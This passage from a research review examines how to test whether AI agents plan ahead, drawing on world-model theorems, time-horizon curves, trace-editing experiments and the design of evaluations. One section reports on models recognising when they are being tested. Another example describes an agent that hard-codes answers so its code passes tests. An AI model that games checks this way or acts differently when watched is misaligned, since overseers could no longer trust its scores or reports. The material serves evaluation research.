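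In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn at random around a hidden average and had to continue the list. Llama's first numbers were often too low. When the true average was 10, they averaged −1.91, and later numbers moved closer to 10. When Llama continued a list it had written itself, its first number averaged 9.39. The effect was weaker in Qwen and did not appear at every average.

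Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can have the right plan but begin badly. If that also happened in agent tasks, a test that scores only the first choice would sometimes fail an agent that can look ahead. But the numbers that follow a random number don't make it better or worse, so in this task a model has no later outcome to work out. The experiment shows a bias that fades, which might have nothing to do with planning. Yan and colleagues also question whether the results extend to free text.

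These findings concern what a model does internally as it writes. An agent that reasons in text before acting can also look ahead in that text, so an agent with weak internal planning is not necessarily purely reactive.

### What success at many goals requires

These studies all examined particular networks, but the theorem by Richens and colleagues applies to any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, however it was trained. A small example shows how a tester can recover a world model from the agent's choices between paired goals.

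Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The tester gives the agent a task it can complete in either of two ways, both of which involve pulling the lever ten times. One succeeds if the door opens more than r times, and the other if it opens r times or fewer. The agent's first move commits it to one of them.

When r is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a competent agent commits to "more". When r is 7, the chance of more than seven openings is only 38%, so it commits to "seven or fewer". The tester can infer from this switch that the lever works about 70% of the time. Any value between about 65% and 74% would produce the same switch, so a finer estimate requires more pulls and therefore longer goals.

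An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which adds to the error. Even then, the error stays within the limit given earlier:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here P is the true probability, n is the depth, meaning the largest number of sub-goals in sequence, and 1 − δ is the agent's minimum success rate as a share of the best possible rate. The table shows the limit for an event with P = 0.5.

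| Depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Guessing 0.5 for any probability is off by at most 0.5, so the bound in the first row is uninformative. With δ = 0.1, the formula becomes informative at a depth of four. The right-hand column shows that even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode a fairly accurate model if it maintains that rate over very long goals.

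Rare events are an exception. If an event has a 1% chance, the model's estimate of that chance may be off by up to 0.021 for an agent with a depth of 51 and δ = 0.1, which is about twice the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem, so competence at this level doesn't guarantee that its model includes a disaster caused by one action in a hundred.

Richens and colleagues proved their companion result about agents that pursue only immediate goals by constructing one that chooses perfectly whatever the transition probability is. It makes the same choices in every case, so the probability cannot be inferred from them. Such an agent may still have a world model, but it does not need one to succeed.

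Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment and gave some more experience than others. The agents with more experience could handle longer sequences of sub-goals. As the sequence length n that agents could handle increased, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula.

### A model that the agent may not consult

As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the agent may not use the recovered model to plan. Suppose a programmer runs a perfect planner on every goal the tester will use and records the correct first move for each in a table. An agent that looks up its moves in this table makes the same choices as the planner, so the tester recovers the same probability from it. As with the note in the maze, the lookahead happened before the agent had to choose.

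Such a table need not be large, because the proof uses only about n goals to estimate each probability, and an agent could store the answers to all of them. But an agent could not store an answer to every possible goal in an environment with, for example, 20 states and 5 actions. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so a sequence of 51 sub-goals, each naming one combination, can take 100^51 forms, or 1 followed by 102 zeros.

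This counts against a simple table but does not establish lookahead. An agent can pursue a long sequence one sub-goal at a time if it has stored the best action for reaching each target from each state. Storing these actions takes at most a few thousand entries in this environment, and the agent never has to consider the sub-goals after the next one. Choices between two alternatives are more demanding because the better first move may depend on what happens much later. A test of lookahead should therefore use enough new choices of this kind to rule out stored answers.

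Researchers can also look for a world model by editing a network's internal state and checking that its behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues argue that expecting a consistent change almost assumes that the agent has a causal model of its world, so using this method to prove that such a model exists risks circular reasoning. This objection has less force against the Sokoban experiments, which tested whether an already decoded plan controls the agent's moves.

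The theorem also assumes that the agent observes its whole environment and that the environment's rules stay the same. An agent working on a website or in a large collection of files sees only part of its environment at a time, and it is unclear what the agent would need to know about the hidden part to succeed.

In earlier work, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. An agent might therefore succeed at every goal in a fixed environment and still choose wrongly after a path changes, because it never learned which parts of the environment depend on which.

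Richens and colleagues also describe a variant of the theorem for agents with mistaken beliefs. If an agent chooses almost perfectly according to its own model, the same paired goals can be used to recover that model, including its errors. This could help to explain why an agent fails a revaluation test. Suppose an agent in the two-room maze is shown that the far door is locked and still turns right. If its choices between other goals show that it believes the door is open, it did not learn of the change. If they show that it knows the door is locked, it had the information it needed at the junction and did not use it.

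## How can one tell whether success on a long task depends on looking ahead?

An agent's success on a long task depends on lookahead only if it would succeed less often when information about later steps could not influence its earlier ones. An agent can look ahead throughout a task without needing to, for instance if its cached scores already favour the path it simulates. A success rate alone does not show whether the agent needed lookahead, even when the task is very long.

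### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose a task has N steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability p^N. With 100 steps, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 90% of the time. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second.

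The more reliable agent can handle tasks ten times as long, but the calculation doesn't depend on how it chooses its steps. The 1% could be the rate at which a reactive agent misreads a cue or the rate at which a lookahead agent miscalculates. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, voting raised p until the system could make a million correct moves, even though no call looked beyond the next position. Lookahead also doesn't prevent execution errors. An agent that chooses every step with perfect foresight but mistypes one command in fifty finishes only 13% of 100-step tasks.

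Recovering from mistakes also raises the score. If the 99% agent repairs nine of every ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps make the task fail, and it also succeeds 90% of the time. Such repairs can be reactive, since the agent can respond to an error message without looking ahead. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, read a sample of failed runs and found that models seemed to have become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. Better recovery may therefore partly explain why agents can now complete longer tasks.

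### The half-life of an agent

METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. To calculate this, METR estimates how long people need for each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. In the 2025 study, which used 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80% success.

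At the University of Oxford, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained this decline with a constant failure rate. For every minute that a person would need for the task, the agent runs the same risk of failing, however far it has already got. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that has a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. The formula puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 of the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord considered this close enough to the measured 15 minutes, given the noise in the data.

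One would expect a constant failure rate if long tasks were chains of short ones and failing any short task ended the attempt. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that METR's tasks have this structure and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Even if the tasks do have this structure, an agent could complete each short task by looking ahead or by reacting.

Horizons have since grown. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, a rise from one hour to 16 means that this risk fell from about 1.2% to about 0.07% for each minute a human would need. Better foresight or more accurate reactions could have contributed to that drop.

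### What the shape of the curve leaves open

The constant-rate model soon ran into trouble. METR had found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the model predicts a factor of about three. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after seeing a reanalysis that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

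S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate appears to fall as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for agents with the same 50% horizon.

| k | Success at a quarter of the horizon | Success at the horizon | Success at four times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
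| 1 (constant rate) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

The success curve can make it look as though an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, perhaps because it has settled on a good plan, even when the risk stays constant during each task. This happens if, for example, half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes.

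| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 20 minutes | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 80 minutes | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

A single constant failure rate that gives 73% success at 10 minutes would give 8% at 80 minutes. The actual figure is 36%, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that neither of the two kinds of curve researchers usually fit to METR's data can rule out a failure risk that rises within each task, however precisely they measure the curve.

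Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes within the task. In the example, the chance that two runs of a 10-minute task both succeed is the average of 0.50² and 0.96², or 58%, which is also the chance that one run of a 20-minute task succeeds. If the risk within each task is constant, requiring two successes lowers the success rate as much as doubling the task's length. It lowers the rate less than doubling does if the risk rises within tasks, and more if the risk falls.

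Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling risk. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rising risk, the opposite of what Ord had concluded. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed a rising risk.

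These results also rest on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that the first hour of a two-hour task resembles a one-hour task. If the second assumption is wrong, an apparent rise could mean only that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

Even if researchers knew how the risk of failure changes during a task, they would not know how the agent chooses its steps. Risk may rise because early choices made without foresight cause trouble later, or because the growing record of the run makes a reactive agent less accurate. It may fall because the agent made a good plan at the start, or because it has learned by trial and error which tools work. Suppose a wrong choice at step 3 becomes fatal at step 36. An agent that does not look ahead will often fail at step 36, and so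 will one that looks ten steps ahead, because at step 3 it can see only as far as step 13.

Zhao cites an observation by Nguyen and Fithian that may be more useful than the curve. When METR ran the same agent on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent. Many failures therefore seem to depend on the particular combination of agent and task rather than on chance. Some of these tasks may contain an early choice that the agent always gets wrong, while others may need a fact or skill that it lacks. A tester has to intervene in the run to distinguish between these causes.

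### Forcing the first step

Wang and colleagues had a model answer questions by moving through a graph of facts. When they forced the first step, lookahead lost its advantage over greedy choice and beam search, whether that step was correct or a trap that made every strategy fail.

The researchers identified the traps without using the agent. For each question, they scored every possible first move by the local rating that the greedy strategy used. They then checked where each move led within a part of the graph known to contain the answer. A trap was a move that had one of the highest local ratings but left the answer out of reach or much farther away than some other move did. Every question had at least one first move that left the answer within reach.

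They also recorded what happened when the strategies chose freely. Their own planner, FLARE, simulated paths up to three moves long, rated each path as a whole, and used the ratings to choose the next move. After each move, it planned again from the new position.

| What happened | Greedy choice | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
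| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Some failures after a forced trap follow from the definition of a trap, which includes first moves that put the answer out of reach. No strategy can recover from those, so only the traps that lengthen the path can test recovery. The tasks were also short. Questions in one of the three data sets need one or two moves, and those in another typically need two to four. The ordinary lookahead strategy simulated two moves, so its simulation could often reach the answer from the start. In a two-move question, the first step is half the task, so its importance there doesn't show that first steps matter as much in a task with hundreds of steps.

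A more basic limit is that the experimenters imposed the greedy rule. Their program took the move with the highest local rating, even where the model might have chosen differently on its own. The comparison therefore measures how much lookahead helps in these tasks, but not whether language models look ahead. The analysis of traps and first errors used LLaMA 3.1 8B by default, a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models in the overall comparison also benefited from planning. In one setting, FLARE raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.2% under the greedy rule to 73.6%.

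A separate test in a simulated household suggests that training can sometimes improve an agent's success about as much as adding a planner. A language-model agent called ReAct, which reasons and acts one step at a time, completed 61.3% of the tasks, and adding the FLARE planner raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning completed 77.4%, although Wang and colleagues classify it as having only partial lookahead.

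Forcing an agent to take a particular step can show that success depends on getting that step right. But the agent may get it right without looking ahead, by using a cached value or a helpful cue. To show that success depends on lookahead, a tester also has to show that information about later steps determines the early choice.

### Removing the deeper reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can remove parts of it and check whether the action changes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, did this with models playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves.

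The researchers collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models. Another language model turned each trace into a search tree, a branching diagram of the moves the player had considered, the replies it had imagined, and any moves after those. On 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, the model's trees nearly matched the person's.

Chen and colleagues then compared several rules for predicting the player's move from its tree. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches with a formula that counts features such as three pieces in a row. It then works back from those scores, assuming that each player picks the best continuation for itself. The myopic rule applies the formula only to the board immediately after the player's own move.

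For example, suppose move X leads to a position worth 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −3. Move Y leads to a position worth 3, and the best reply reduces it to 2. The myopic rule picks X because 5 is more than 3, and the full-tree rule picks Y because 2 is more than −3. A third rule mixes the two values, giving the deeper one a weight of γ, which here measures the influence of deeper positions and not the discount per step of delay:

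X = 5(1 − γ) − 3γ = 5 − 8γ

Y = 3(1 − γ) + 2γ = 3 − γ.

This rule switches from X to Y when γ exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When only one rule was right, it was the myopic rule in 1,236 cases and the full-tree rule in 512. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. With a broader set of board features, γ was still zero for ten models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so those three may have given deeper positions some weight.

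A player that follows the myopic rule still looks one step ahead, because it considers the board after its own move. The formula that scores that board can also substitute for further lookahead. If it heavily penalizes leaving the opponent with three in a row, the player will block that line without considering the winning reply. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games, so a learned response to threats may have partly replaced deeper search.

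The researchers next edited the traces of three models, had each model choose a move again based on the remaining text, and counted how often the move changed. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision. They also removed the branch about the chosen move, then put parts of it back. For comparison, they did the same with the largest branch about a move the model had not chosen.

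| What the trace lacked | Moves changed, chosen branch | Moves changed, unchosen branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0–2.1% | – |
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0–60.2% | 0.0–1.2% |
| The same, with shallow paragraphs restored | 2.5–4.5% | 0.0–2.1% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs also restored | 2.1–3.7% | 0.0–1.7% |

The written reasoning influenced the choice, since removing the chosen branch often changed the move. But restoring the shallow paragraphs was almost enough to bring back the original move, and also restoring the deeper ones made little difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead without acting on it.

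### What a shallow paragraph may contain

The result depends on what counts as shallow. The researchers restored a paragraph at this stage if the only future moves it named were possible next moves for the player. A sentence such as "the top corner is winning" would qualify, even if the model had reached that verdict by working through five moves. The labelling scheme had a category for such verdicts at the end of a branch, but the rule for restoring paragraphs didn't exclude them. A model that reads the verdict can use it without repeating the calculation, so its choice of move could still have depended on deep lookahead.

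The prediction results count against this explanation. If the verdicts reflected deep search, the full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better than the myopic rule, but it predicted them worse. However, the full-tree rule valued the final positions with a formula rather than the models' own written judgements. If a model judged those positions differently from the formula, the comparison would underestimate how much the model relied on them.

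A further experiment could separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the reasoning. One version of the trace would keep the shallow paragraphs but delete every judgement of the chosen move. If the model still chose that move, it would not need a verdict carried over from deeper search. Removing a whole branch also removes most mentions of the move, so some of the 32–60% may have changed because the trace no longer named the move as an option. To test this, another version would restore only a neutral sentence naming it as one.

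After the edit, each model could write at most 64 tokens, which is enough for a move but not for a new analysis. The experiment therefore tested which written text the models used, not whether they could have looked ahead again.

The evidence comes from one game, and the editing experiment from three models. Chen and colleagues could analyse only models that revealed their full reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, because the developers of the leading commercial models provided only summaries. Stronger models have appeared since. The models also searched less deeply than people do, with an average maximum depth between 1.00 and 3.48 moves, so they often had little deep reasoning to use or ignore. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model often makes mistakes when it imagines later positions, relying on the nearest one may even be the better policy.

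### The same information, early or late

A tester can control when an agent receives information about a later step, instead of editing the agent's reasoning. If the agent uses that information to make an early choice, it should do better when the information arrives before the choice than after it.

In a hypothetical version of this test, an agent organises an exhibition in 40 steps. At step 3, it reserves one of three halls and cannot switch later. One hall has a water supply, another has a goods lift, and the third has blackout blinds. At step 36, the agent has to install the main exhibit, which needs exactly one of these features. For each run, the designer randomly picks a live coral reef, a steam engine or a display of glowing minerals as the main exhibit.

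The test uses two tasks with the same length and the same steps. In the linked task, the exhibit goes into the hall that the agent reserved at step 3. In the unlinked task, it goes into a separate gallery that has all three facilities, so any hall will do. A letter naming the exhibit arrives either before step 3 or at step 30. The invented success rates are as follows:

| Task | Letter arrives early | Letter arrives late | Difference |
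|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Unlinked | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

The unlinked task shows how much an early letter helps for other reasons, such as giving the agent more time to prepare the installation. Subtracting this effect gives a measure of dependence:

(70 − 30) − (80 − 78) = 38 points.

The steps are matched so that ordinary slips aren't mistaken for a lack of foresight. An agent that gets each step right about 99.4% of the time will complete a 40-step task near 80% of the time. If the linked task had more steps or harder ones, the agent might fail more often for that reason alone.

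If the agent is equally reliable at the other steps in both tasks, the designer can also use these figures to estimate how often it reserved the right hall. The estimate is 70/80, or about 88% of runs, with an early letter and 30/78, or about 38%, with a late one, which is close to the one in three expected from guessing. The designer can then check these estimates against the actual reservations. If the early letter raised the success rate without changing the reservations, something else must have caused the gain.

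With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the 38-point effect is about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 10-point effect would take more runs. With 750 in each condition, the standard error would be about 3 points.

The tester could complete the argument by forcing the step, as Wang and colleagues did. If the tester reserves the right hall for the agent in the linked task, success with a late letter should rise from 30% to nearly 80%. If the tester reserves a wrong one, success with an early letter should fall to zero. Together, the results would establish that the letter changes the reservation and that the reservation determines success. The test with announced constraints measures only a shift in the next step, which may not affect the outcome.

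An agent can have a high score and low dependence. Suppose the exhibit is always a coral reef, and the agent has learned from earlier exhibitions to reserve the hall with water. It succeeds about 80% of the time in the linked task whether the letter arrives early or late, so its dependence is close to zero. It might be able to look ahead, and might even do so at step 3, but it doesn't need to. An agent that reserves halls at random and reads the letter only at step 36 also has a dependence close to zero, but it succeeds only about 27% of the time in the linked task.

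A high figure can still mislead if the agent has learned to match exhibits with halls. An agent trained on many exhibitions may have learned to reserve the hall with water whenever the early letter mentions a coral reef, without considering step 36. The unlinked task can test for this, because there the exhibit goes elsewhere and the agent has no reason to match the hall to it. If the agent still reserves the hall with water whenever the letter mentions a coral reef, it is probably following a stored association. The designer can strengthen the test by making the hall with water slightly more expensive, so that an agent that works out where the exhibit will go has a reason to avoid that hall in the unlinked task.

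### Editing a written plan

In the Sokoban experiments, researchers edited a network's internal plan, and the network's moves changed. If an agent writes a plan before it starts, a tester can try something similar by pausing the agent, changing a line of the plan and letting it continue.

A tester can check for lookahead by changing a later line of the plan and observing how the agent carries out the current step. Suppose line 3 of an exhibition plan says "reserve a hall" and line 36 says "install the coral reef". The tester changes line 36 to "install the steam engine" and observes which hall the agent reserves. Changing line 3 to "reserve the hall with the goods lift" would reveal little about lookahead, because an agent that did so might only be following the instruction.

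| Edit | An agent that reads only the current line | An agent that works out the hall from line 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Line 36 names a different exhibit | Same choice as before | Reserves the hall that suits the new exhibit |
| Line 36 names the same exhibit in other words | Same choice as before | Same choice as before |
| Line 36 is missing | Same choice as before | Has to guess, unless it knows the exhibit from elsewhere |

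The reworded version shows how much an edit disturbs the agent regardless of its content. Suppose the agent moves to the steam engine's hall in 60% of runs after the tester changes the exhibit, but in only 5% after the tester changes the wording. That 55-point difference is evidence that the later line influenced the reservation. To test whether success also depends on that line, the tester can let the runs continue, with the steam engine as the actual exhibit in half of them and the coral reef in the other half. An agent that relies on the edited plan should succeed more often when the exhibit is the steam engine.

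The agent must not have other information that contradicts the edit. If the original letter is still in its input, an agent that compares the two may sensibly rely on the letter and ignore the altered line, which the tester could mistake for indifference to the plan. The tester therefore has to change the letter to match the edit or remove it from the input. The same applies to any of the agent's earlier reasoning that remains in the input, since it may also mention the exhibit.

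If the edits make no difference, the written plan may have no influence on the reservation. The agent could still be looking ahead in its internal activity or in new text it writes at step 3. Deleting the whole plan would show whether the agent needs it. If the agent still succeeds in 70% of the linked runs with an early letter and 30% with a late one, it doesn't need the written plan. Its success still depends on having information about step 36 when it chooses at step 3.

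## How should the tests be built for language-model agents?

Psychologists study animals by changing part of a task and watching the next choice. Cherep, Singh and Maes argue in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2025) that researchers should study AI agents the same way, by observing their actions, perturbing their environment and interpreting the result. A longer version, *Position* (2026), gives the example of two agents that fix a bug. Both agents' code passes every test, but one agent hard-coded answers for the failing cases, while the other corrected the underlying error.

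They also state the point formally. Let M(π) be the score of an agent with policy π, and φ(π) a property that the score might not reflect, such as whether the agent looks ahead. If two agents have M(πA) = M(πB) but φ(πA) ≠ φ(πB), the score does not identify the property. A behavioral test adds a measurement, B(π), that differs between agents whenever φ does. In the two-room maze, M is the number of points collected, and B could be the agent's first turn after the tester locks the far door.

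With language models, several things that don't arise with rats or spiders can distort B.

### Tasks the model has read about

A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the marshmallow test and thousands of puzzles, so the model may repeat a published answer. One precaution is to rename everything in a task while keeping its structure.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, 40 problems from Blocksworld, a standard planning task in which a program restacks blocks one at a time. They replaced a growing share of the names of actions and relations with meaningless tokens, which left the shortest solutions the same length. The model produced a valid plan for 67.5% of the problems with ordinary names and 40.0% with every name replaced. The 95% confidence intervals (52–80% and 26–55%)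 overlap slightly because there were so few problems.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems from eight kinds of planning task, then replaced all the names with random strings.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
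| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional search program | 234 | 234 |

Because the problems were new, the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. The performance losses show how much the models relied on familiar words, but don't necessarily show that they looked ahead less. In the Blocksworld study, the extra failures were malformed or impossible actions, some of which could come from trouble copying or interpreting strange tokens.

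Renaming may also leave a task recognisable. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Sokoban, Blocksworld and two other tasks from their structure alone. Renaming reduced the number of problems it solved by seven both in those four tasks (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never identified (from 141 to 134). Recognition therefore does not explain why it did so well with random names, but this may not be true of other models.

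It is better to invent both the names and the rule that links the early step to the late one. Each rule can then be tested under many sets of names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty such sets for Blocksworld, with action names that include ordinary words used out of place, such as "harvest" and "ignite", and invented words, such as "flixate" and "grample". If an agent's score varies widely between sets, its choices depend on the names as well as the rule.

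### Prompts that ask for planning

Debnath and colleagues told the model to reason through the changes of state before answering. Corrêa and colleagues included two solved examples and a checklist of common mistakes. Such help is reasonable when testing whether a model can plan, but it hides whether the model would plan unprompted. Neither study measured the effect of this help.

The effect can be large. In the test where the reliable group of tools changed without warning, adding one instruction made DeepSeek-V4-Pro use the reliable group consistently. In a 2026 web-shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues, agents were far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges.

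The main version of a test should therefore state the task without mentioning planning or later steps. A second version can add "consider how each choice affects later steps", and a third can add an irrelevant sentence of the same length. An agent that passes only the second version can look ahead that far but doesn't do so by default.

### Recognising a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the activations of all six open models it examined also distinguish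 the two situations.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and co-workers found that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested, and that Nayan and co-workers found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Neither finding establishes whether recognising a test affects lookahead. If a model checks later steps more carefully when it recognises a test, the results would show that it can look ahead but overstate how often it does so in ordinary use.

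A designer can base the task on records of real work and put the critical choice among routine steps. A separate copy of the model being tested can then judge whether the finished transcripts look like tests. The real transcripts used for comparison should come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in these judgements.

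In half the runs, the designer can also tell the agent that it is being tested, then compare its first choices with those in the other half. If the choices are the same, recognising the test probably has little influence on them, unless the agent had already recognised it without being told. The comparison is therefore most useful for variants that the separate copy mistook for real work.

### What the surrounding software supplies

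The software around a model, often called a scaffold or harness, controls what the model sees and remembers, and it can greatly affect test scores. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7% with the second harness when reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

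These scores measure success at games, not lookahead, but the same software could change the result of a lookahead test. Preserved reasoning may contain a plan from an earlier step, which works like the note in the maze. ARC Prize describes this reasoning as opaque, so an outside tester could not check it for such a plan.

Other benchmarks give mixed results on how much the scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three open models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks and found that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that the set of tasks an agent solves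 can change even when the average effect is small.

A scaffold may even give the agent answers to the test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report that one official scaffold for τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, loads worked examples that overlap with the test questions.

The designer should save everything the software puts into the model's input and run the model in at least two scaffolds, one that supplies only the history of the run and the one people will use. If the agent passes only when a separate component writes a plan for it, the complete system looks ahead, but the test hasn't shown that the model does so alone.

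### Misreading the situation

An agent may also fail because it has misunderstood the task. Arghal and colleagues point out that a wrong objective, a misread situation and an inability to work out the right actions can produce very similar behavior. In their grids, many of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the map decoded from its activations. They showed the model the whole grid partly because language models, including leading ones, backtracked needlessly when they could see only part of it.

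The test needs a control version in which the step that comes late in the long version comes immediately after the choice. The agent has to read the same documents and make the same inference, but it doesn't have to look as far ahead. An agent that fails the control may have misread the documents or been unable to combine them, so its failure in the long version is weak evidence of how far ahead it looks.

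### What known programs would do

A designer can check a test by running it on reference agents, programs whose way of choosing is known. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2023 robotics study by Raffin and co-workers that compared trained walking policies with a simple oscillator, which moves in a fixed rhythm and ignores its sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks, so an agent could score well without responding to what it sensed. Adding sensor noise separated the two, because the trained policies got much worse while the oscillator kept working.

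Seven reference agents would cover the main possibilities for lookahead. Four are reactive agents from the earlier examples: an immediate-cue rule, a wall-follower (for detours only), a cached-value learner and a successor-representation learner. The other three are planners that have the current rules, including any change, and simulate 1, 3 or 10 moves ahead. They compare the rewards within that range and choose at random if there is no difference.

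The table below is derived from these definitions, not from measurements. It assumes that the two learners practise the first three tasks beforehand and get one attempt at the changed or new part of each of the other four. The matched-tool test is modelled on the crows' task, with tools that have all earned food equally often. The number of moves includes the choice.

| Test | Moves to the outcome | Immediate cue | Wall-follower | Cached value | Successor representation | Planner, depth 1 | Planner, depth 3 | Planner, depth 10 |
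|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detour | 6 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Delay choice | 8 | Fail | – | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Familiar preparation | 8 | Fail | – | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Matched tool | 8 | Fail | – | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Reward revaluation | 2 | Fail | – | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Path revaluation | 2 | Fail | – | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
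| Announced constraint | 8 | Fail | – | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The two revaluation rows use the two-room maze, and an agent passes only if it turns the correct way both before and after the change. If only the turn after the change counted, the immediate-cue rule and the depth-1 planner would pass, because they always turn left and left becomes correct when room B is empty or locked.

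The cached-value learner passes three of the seven tests and the depth-3 planner passes only two, so counting passes would rank a reactive agent above one that looks ahead. Which tests an agent passes is more informative, because no reactive agent in the table passes the matched-tool, path-revaluation or announced-constraint test. If a reactive agent passes one of these three when the designer runs it, the task probably contains a cue that reveals the answer.

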